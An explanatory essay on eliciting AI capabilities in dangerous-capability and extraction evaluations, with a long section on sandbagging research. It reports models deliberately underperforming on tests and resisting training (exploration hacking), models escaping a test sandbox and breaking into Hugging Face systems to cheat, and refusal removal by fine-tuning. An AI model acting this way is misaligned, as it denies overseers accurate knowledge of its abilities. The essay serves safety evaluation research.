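The test would also give developers a reason to make extraction harder without removing anything from the weights. They could do this by training a chatbot to refuse extraction requests or by adding a filter. That incentive may be sensible if the aim is to protect the market for the originals, but it is harder to justify if the question is whether the model contains a copy.

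Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues would separate proof of memorization from proof of copying in the legal sense. Extraction rates partly support this separation, because they count matching words whether or not copyright protects them. A 43-word match with a news article could consist mostly of a politician's quoted statement, in which the newspaper has no copyright. The publishers allow for this by removing quotations before comparing articles with the training data, and an expert could do the same with a model's outputs.

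The longer a match is, the more likely the two questions are to have the same answer. If a model outputs thousands of consecutive words of a novel, the passage almost certainly includes the author's own expression and is overwhelming evidence of memorization. Most of the matches in the OpenAI case are far shorter, so someone will have to read them to find out what they copy.

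## Elicitation in dangerous-capability evaluations

AI developers and government institutes run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The results help a developer decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Unlike extraction tests, these evaluations have no original text to compare the output with. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the tester gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

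The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. Researchers can't measure it exactly because they don't know what the best possible elicitation would achieve. They can only measure how much the score changes when they alter part of the procedure.

### Refusals and wrong answers

A model can score zero entirely because it refuses to answer, as can happen when testers try to extract text from a chatbot. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, the copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

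A model that complies can still answer incorrectly. On another test, which involves finding errors in ordinary laboratory procedures, the retrained copy scored below the expert baseline of 54%. In the cybersecurity tests, the released model never refused, so refusals did not cause its failures there.

Testers therefore need to report refusals separately. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. According to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR asked OpenAI to distinguish refusals from failures that showed a lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing scores for a version it had trained only to stop refusing.

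A developer can also switch off the safeguards around a model for the test. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the filter on biological content disabled. The model beat every expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, though the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. Outside researchers rarely get this access, so their scores are more likely to include refusals.

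A model may have the specialist skills for a long task and still fail to complete it. Most of the cybersecurity failures that Wallace and colleagues saw happened for such reasons as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches. In a 2026 comparison of open and closed models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not tell whether a model lacked cyber skills or couldn't sustain a plan through a long attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The distinction matters because better software around the model might fix poor planning.

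### Computation per task

Researchers at AISI measured how much a larger budget helps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five general tests and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models. Each model could use millions of tokens per attempt, summarize its earlier work when the text grew too long, and submit up to 999 answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the study's limit:

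| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

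The gains in software are small partly because neither budget even doubled. On HealthBench, however, a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

None of these five tests measures a hazard, but the two cybersecurity tests do. One consists of 71 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. To judge whether a score was still rising at the token limit, McFadyen and colleagues calculated

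growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

This gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million, its growth is about 10 points. They counted a score as still rising if growth was at least 1 point, or only 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this lenient standard, all ten models were still improving on the 71 challenges at 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. Their scores are lower bounds, even at budgets far beyond what most evaluations allow.

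A fixed budget can also hide progress between generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving up to the limit. A developer who reuses last year's budget may therefore underestimate this year's model more than last year's.

### Attempts and feedback

A tester can use a fixed token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting the budget into ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any succeeded raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse than with a single long attempt. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the budget can miss ability on some tests.

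Feedback also changes the result. Letting a model submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what a person without the answer key could get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was correct, and that person could not tell which one it was.

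Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the hazard. A hacker can see whether an attack works, but someone following laboratory advice may need weeks to discover that it was wrong. The realistic number of attempts depends on who is trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code on its own computers, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed in a live network.

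### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A tester can put worked examples or hints in the prompt and let the model browse the web or run code. The tester can also choose the scaffold, which is the software that supplies these tools and keeps the model working through repeated steps. Hints alone can determine the result. In OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored 0% without them.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general tasks such as searching the web and reading files. It covered five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three attempts planned per question. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, the model writes a full plan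 before it starts.

The scaffold made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 at the harder of the two levels tested, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds at that level was only 6 points. But writing a plan first cut the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the easier questions to 23%, about half its best.

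The scaffold can change which model looks stronger. With ReAct, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored Opus at the harder level, about 69% to 56%. With the planner, actor and rater, Opus outscored Gemini, 84% to 75%.

The 28-point gap leaves out many of Opus's attempts with the more elaborate scaffolds, which a software fault interrupted. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points and Opus no longer overtakes Gemini. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points, since the interrupted attempts may have been on harder questions. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a different way of browsing the web, so the gap isn't due to scaffold structure alone.

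Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but at the harder level Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, gained the most from it. Elicitation gaps may therefore not shrink as models improve.

A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The test doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but it shows how much the setup can matter for a current model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported a score of 70.3% on the standard setup (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

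The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its private reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. Switching from the standard setup to the adapted one raised the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost from $26,000 to $19,000.

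OpenAI had complained about an earlier version of the official setup, on which its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the low score partly to software that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off old context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both have a point, but a safety test needs the higher score because people who want to misuse a model can pick whichever setup works best.

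### Fine-tuning for the worst case

AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. Testing only the released version is therefore not enough.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing and could collect specialist data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to make it better at biology or hacking.

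In biology, scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. The retrained model beat OpenAI's o3, an earlier closed model, by one point on one of four tests and did worse on the other three. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. In cybersecurity, the training helped little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and none of the other methods tested added more than four points.

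OpenAI based its case for release on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If the retrained gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

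The strength of this argument depends on how sound the judgement about o3 is and how much effort went into the retraining. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which an attacker might try to do.

METR was concerned instead that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the "High" level, though it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them, so outsiders can see the scores but not how close they came to the "High" level. METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text.

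In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines ran a similar test before publishing the weights of its model Inkling. It fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the copies gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to other open models. It publishes no scores, so readers can't check the comparison. The fine-tuning it describes only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model in the dangerous subjects. The result is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's about what a determined attacker could achieve.

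### One success in ten

A government test from the same month shows how easily an evaluation could miss an ability. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be published. They disabled the safeguards on the American models used for comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

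The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) also report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. They conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access.

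The average alone would have hidden the one complete attack in ten attempts. If the true success rate is 10%, five attempts would produce no complete attack 59% of the time. The one success shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate well, since the result is compatible with true rates from about 0.3% to 45%.

### What it takes to rule an ability out

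The same evaluation included 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. If the tasks were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that Kimi K3 would succeed on fewer than about 7% of similar ones. That limit may not hold with a better scaffold, more attempts or fine-tuning, all of which anyone with the weights could try.

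To rule out an ability, a tester has to argue that no realistic actor would do much better. Let S be the measured score, G the most that such an actor could add through better elicitation, and T the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. The argument works only if

S + G < T

Suppose a model scores 40% and the danger threshold is 60%. An extra 6 points from better elicitation, the gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.5 on GAIA, would leave the model safely below the threshold, but an extra 28, the gap for Opus, would put it above. The same three scaffolds produced both gaps, so a tester can't simply use another model's G. G grows over time as people invent better scaffolds and computing gets cheaper. It must also allow for a model that deliberately underperforms.

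*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful ability, and that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. This is right if ruling out an ability means being certain, but a release decision can be made without certainty. The case for ruling out a dangerous level of ability is fairly strong if the tester has put in at least as much effort as the expected attacker would, several different methods have stopped raising the score, and the score is far below the threshold.

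OpenAI's cybersecurity results for gpt-oss come close to meeting these conditions, because each extra method added little and the model made no progress in the simulated networks without hints. The biology results are less reassuring because the retrained model already scored above the expert baseline on one test and roughly level with o3 on several others, which leaves less margin if better elicitation raises its scores.

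### Scores that are too high

Solving a task shows that a model has the ability being tested only if the model did it without access to the answer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat. Their scores on the intended tasks are therefore unreliable, though the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability.

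Ordinary web access can have the same effect, because people post solutions to well-known challenges. Wallace and colleagues blocked every site they could find with solutions to their hacking challenges, along with any page that contained an answer, and saw no cheating. Thinking Machines instead gave a score of zero, on one programming test, to any attempt that found the solution through a web search (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026).

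It is harder to keep test answers out of a model's training data. GAIA's validation answers are public, so some of the high scores in Starace's study may reflect memorized answers. One remedy is to write new questions. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, experts supplied laboratory procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online. A tester who fine-tunes a model also has to keep the training questions separate from the test questions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its easier hacking challenges, so it reported the retrained model's results only on the professional-level ones.

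The test itself may also be faulty. METR found that an early version of the laboratory-procedures test overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. The error could have mattered a great deal, because that test was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

Even a genuine success can overstate the practical danger. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route that works. Kimi K3's success shows that the model can follow such a route to the end, but it is only weak evidence of how the model would fare against a well-defended company.

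### Old models in academic papers

Academic papers tend to understate what AI can do, because many test old models and elicit them weakly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. Few of these papers concern dangerous abilities, but policymakers who rely on them could underestimate current models.

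The audit compares the best model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran the test. It measures the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

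The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't include a test date. For those, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Under other assumptions, the median ranged from 3.8 to 14.8 points. For the 746 papers with a stated test date and a scored model, the median was only 3.52 points. Those papers may reflect more careful work than most, but 3.52 is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on an assumed date.

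The evidence on weak reporting is clearer. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and testers can turn this on or off. Of the papers that covered such models and had readable full text, only 21.2% reported which setting they used. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

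Small weaknesses in a test setup can compound. If each of nine weaknesses leaves a model with 90% of its performance, and they act independently, the model keeps only 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor try to trace a real drop in nine steps, from 80.8% to 9.9% on a software engineering test, but they estimate six of the steps indirectly, and several steps also switch to an older model. They did not rerun any of the papers' tests, so their audit doesn't show how many of the reported failures would remain with a current model and good elicitation.

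## When a model may be withholding ability

When evaluators rule out a dangerous ability, they rely partly on the fact that several elicitation methods have stopped raising the score. That plateau is poor evidence if the model can do the task but answers badly because it is being tested. Researchers call this behavior sandbagging.

### What counts as sandbagging

Sandbagging is usually defined as strategic underperformance on an evaluation (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024). Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) define both terms in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. "Strategic" means that the developer or the AI system itself deliberately caused the low score. "Underperformance" means that the model shows meaningfully less than it can do. A developer might want a low score to avoid regulation, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A model might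 also underperform without being told to, because of goals it acquired in training.

Low scores can have three more ordinary causes than sandbagging: refusal, weak prompting and inability. Refusals are usually visible in the output, so the tester can count them. A weakly prompted model would do better with clearer instructions or better tools, and it does equally badly outside the test. A model that lacks the ability improves only if it is taught the task. When a model is sandbagging, or withholding ability, its performance depends on the context, and its wrong answers can look like genuine errors.

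A model that withholds ability may violate the usual assumption that more effort by the tester brings the score closer to the truth. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of problems, and ten different prompts give scores between 35% and 70%. The tester can infer from the spread that a better prompt may exist. If the model were imitating a weaker one, it might score about 40% with all ten prompts. The tester would see a stable result and conclude that the elicitation gap was small, when it was 40 points. Repeating each question many times might not help either, because every attempt can fail for the same reason.

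### Password-locked models

To find out which methods reveal a hidden ability, researchers need models they know have that ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer as well as they can when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model imitated the poor answers of Pythia 1B.

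The tester then tries to recover the ability without the password. A natural measure of success is

share of gap recovered = (A_elicited − A_locked) / (A_password − A_locked)

where each A is the model's accuracy in that condition. If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% after elicitation, the tester has recovered 45 of 60 points, or 75%.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations (examples of correct answers). For tasks that require a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred, probably because a single-letter answer carries much less information than a whole solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

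The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the answers came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own level with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not bring them up to that level.

### Noise, prompting and steering

Tice and colleagues tried a method that needs no correct answers. They added random noise to a model's weights, at about 100 strengths and with five random seeds, and compared the best score with the original one:

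improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Noise should worsen the performance of a model already using its full ability, but it might disrupt whatever causes a sandbagging model to underperform. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. Most of the sandbagging models were following an instruction to answer badly, and two were password-locked. In another test, Mistral Large was given a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved only 66.6% of 30 problems without being told to underperform, while two noisy versions solved all 30.

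These ratios are less informative because a model's starting score limits how large its ratio can be. A model that starts at 93% can't improve by a factor of more than 1.075, while one that starts at 10% can improve by a factor of ten. The model with the ratio of 10.3 must have started below 10%, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Noise that only made it guess would have raised its score. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary model with an equally low score.

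*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods on password-locked models and on a tougher kind with additional "circuit-breaking" training, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. In these tests, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability, but activation steering could not. Steering adds a fixed quantity to the numbers the model computes while processing a text. For writing code, only fine-tuning worked.

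Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, later tested the released Mistral models from that benchmark. These are the accuracies after each method:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
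| Tester writes the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

Noise recovered almost nothing here. Surprisingly, fine-tuning did far worse on the locked models than putting five examples in the prompt. Too few demonstrations may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues discuss budgets of four and sixteen elsewhere in the study, far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple choice. A weak fine-tuning run can miss an ability that a simple prompt reveals, so a tester should try both fine-tuning and prompting.

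### The auditing games

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether people who weren't told could find out.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were password-locked and had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The other three were benign, though the red team could give them odd habits that did not affect their accuracy. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

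In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
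|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model with inactive layers added | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Judging that none of the five was withholding ability would have been correct for three. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning thresholds, but the errors are too large for exaggeration to explain.

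The blue team's most telling mistake was its judgment of Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B disguised to look larger. The team had that same model as a trusted reference, but it expected Yew to be more capable and read ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of deception. Testers find a low score suspicious only when they expect a higher one, and that expectation can be wrong.

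Reading transcripts worked fairly well in an easier trial game but revealed nothing suspicious about Cedar, which the red team had trained to imitate a real weaker model. The blue team also tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses. Some of these prompts raised the scores of benign models more than Cedar's.

Asking a model directly is no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports the answers of several ordinary models to 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, from which the red team made both Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on three questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on six. Three other models made no false confessions.

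A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The blue team trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

**Fine-tuning.** Training on one correct demonstration from the same test fully recovered the hidden ability of both sandbaggers, though the result for Oak came only after the game because the blue team ran out of time. Training on a different test worked for Cedar but not for Oak, which sandbagged on only one test. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover any hidden ability.

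But benign models improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by ten points, and the trusted reference model gained ten points on a set of reasoning problems. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

Taylor and colleagues also tried adding noise after the game, but this had the same weakness. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not, with considerable overlap. They therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging by fine-tuning on the test itself, which doesn't require knowing which models are sandbagging. The two games included ten models and a single blue team, too few to give a reliable detection rate.

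### Changing the internal state directly

Two studies from 2026 look for the hidden ability inside the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revisit the finding that steering fails. They record a model's activations on the same questions in an honest condition, such as with the password, and in a sandbagging one. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction v. They then change each activation h to

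h − (h · v)v + t\*v

The second term removes any v the activation contains, and the third adds t\*, the average amount in the honest condition. Ordinary steering adds the same amount of v to every activation, however much it already contains.

The difference matters because the lock releases abruptly at a threshold. In one small model, the amount of v averaged −28 when locked and 68 with the password. Accuracy stayed low until the amount reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way between those values, and then rose sharply. Setting the amount to zero, a common alternative, leaves it below the threshold. This recovered only 34% of the gap on average.

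On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting at five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, noise at most 3%, and a random direction almost nothing. Grafting also recovered 99% and 94% on the two locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, so the earlier conclusion about steering depended at least partly on the specific steering method used.

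Grafting used the password to get honest activations, which fine-tuning didn't need, and a real auditor would rarely have the password. When Le and colleagues built a reference without it, they recovered only about 28% of the gap. The reference doesn't have to involve the dangerous subject, since a direction found with school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology. But it has to come from the same kind of sandbagging, because a direction from a model instructed to answer badly recovered nothing from a password-locked model.

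Grafting also failed on circuit-broken models. On the released model, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

Niyigaba and colleagues measure how closely the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, vary together under honest and sandbagging conditions. They sort the heads into groups that normally work together. Under sandbagging, the heads had fewer strong links within their groups in all four models tested. Switching off the heads that lost the most links raised accuracy under sandbagging more than switching off random heads did, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

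They then trained small adjustments to those heads on correct answers and compared this with ordinary fine-tuning. These are the MMLU results for models that had instructions to answer badly, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Model | No intervention | Noise | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 40.7 ± 19.3% | 74.5 ± 11.6% | 76.8 ± 1.6% |
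| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 56.5 ± 7.8% | 57.1 ± 10.9% | 70.3 ± 1.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 24.3% | 33.0 ± 2.8% | 64.9 ± 5.2% | 71.4 ± 2.8% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The main benefit of training the heads is that scores are more consistent from run to run. A tester who ran fine-tuning only once could easily get a score ten points too low.

These models were sandbagging because of a visible instruction, which a tester could delete. The password-locked models are a harder test. On them, the trained heads reached 52.3% and 51.6%, well above fine-tuning but no better overall than putting five examples in the prompt.

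### Does fine-tuning on correct answers settle the matter?

Since fine-tuning has the best record, a tester might argue that it can decide whether a model is withholding an ability. The argument has four premises:

1. The tester has correct answers to tasks like those in the test.
2. If the model has the ability, training on those answers brings it out.
3. The training is too brief to teach the ability to a model that lacks it.
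4. Models that sandbag of their own accord respond to training as the test models do.

If all four are true, a high score after training reveals a hidden ability, and a score that stays low shows a real inability.

The first premise holds for exam questions but often fails for the abilities that matter most. Perhaps no one has a complete solution to a long cyberattack task or an open research problem, and a model may be better than the people who write its demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their own results with Llama 7B suggest that this method could underestimate the newer model's abilities.

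A tester who can check answers but not write them can use reinforcement learning, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves each problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets eight attempts per problem, fewer than one problem in a thousand produces a success to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this in mathematics, where the locked model's visible ability was so poor that reinforcement learning recovered little.

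A model that avoided the rewarded behaviour on purpose would cause the same failure. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to do this on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the models' ability, but fine-tuning on example solutions recovered it quickly, because the training text did not depend on the models' own outputs. This objection is therefore strong against reinforcement learning and much weaker against fine-tuning on correct answers.

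The second premise has good support from password-locked models, but training can also damage a model. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked models to find flaws in code. Their original model, which was not sandbagging, found 71% of the harder flaws. After three kinds of brief fine-tuning, on unrelated chat or on a weaker model's answers, it found 24% to 32%. A low score after fine-tuning could reflect such damage, so the tester should give the same training to a model known to be honest.

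The auditing games are evidence against the third premise. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Removing the lock therefore doesn't explain at least 20 points of the gain. Training may have taught Oak something new, or it may have revealed an ability that wasn't locked, since a benign model may also have an ability all along and need only a better example to show it.

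The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because researchers have few natural cases. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models with the password lock from the start instead of adding it afterwards, and found that unlocking them took two to four times as much data. Taylor and colleagues also warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than a password lock.

Finke and colleagues built a tougher test model to address this. Their password-locked model found 0.7% of the harder flaws at first, 39% after ten rounds of questioning by another model, and 61% after two steps of training on a weaker model's answers. The figures for the tougher model were 0%, 0% and 8%. It still had the ability, since its hidden reasoning named the right flaw about as often as the original model's did. Longer training overcame its resistance. But Finke and colleagues did not fine-tune it on correct answers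 from a capable source, so the result doesn't refute the premise.

The argument justifies caution better than it proves sandbagging. If brief fine-tuning gives a model a dangerous ability, a developer who plans to publish the weights has to act on that, whatever the explanation. A low score after fine-tuning is reassuring when the training answers were correct, the training matched the test, and the same training didn't damage a model that wasn't withholding ability.

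### Reading a low score and a high score

Suppose a model scores 30% with ordinary prompting and 80% after fine-tuning on correct answers. The two scores alone fit at least four explanations:

| Explanation | How it produces 30% and 80% | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model refuses 62.5% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right | Count refusals separately | About 80% on the questions it answers |
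| Weak prompting | The model misunderstands the task or the answer format | Add worked examples to the prompt, and ask the same questions as ordinary work | Examples help, and the score without them is about 30% in both settings |
| Sandbagging | The model does worse because it is under test | Ask the same questions as ordinary work, with no sign of a test | Well above 30% |
| Teaching | The demonstrations supply the ability | Give the same training to a similar model known to lack it | That model also reaches about 80% |

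The explanations can combine, as they apparently did for Oak. In the control for sandbagging, a large difference between tests and ordinary work is strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of a difference doesn't rule it out. A password-locked model would score 30% in both, and so would a model that still recognised the questions as a test.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may answer differently, whether or not it is sandbagging. If it recognises a share r of the questions, the error in the measured score is

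error = r × (score on recognised questions − score the same questions would get if unrecognised)

If a model recognises 80% of the questions as part of a test and does ten points worse on them, the measured score is eight points too low. The score can also be too high, if the model answers more carefully when it recognises a test. Estimating the error requires questions that the model doesn't recognise as part of a test, and these are becoming harder to write.

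The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, found that it mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

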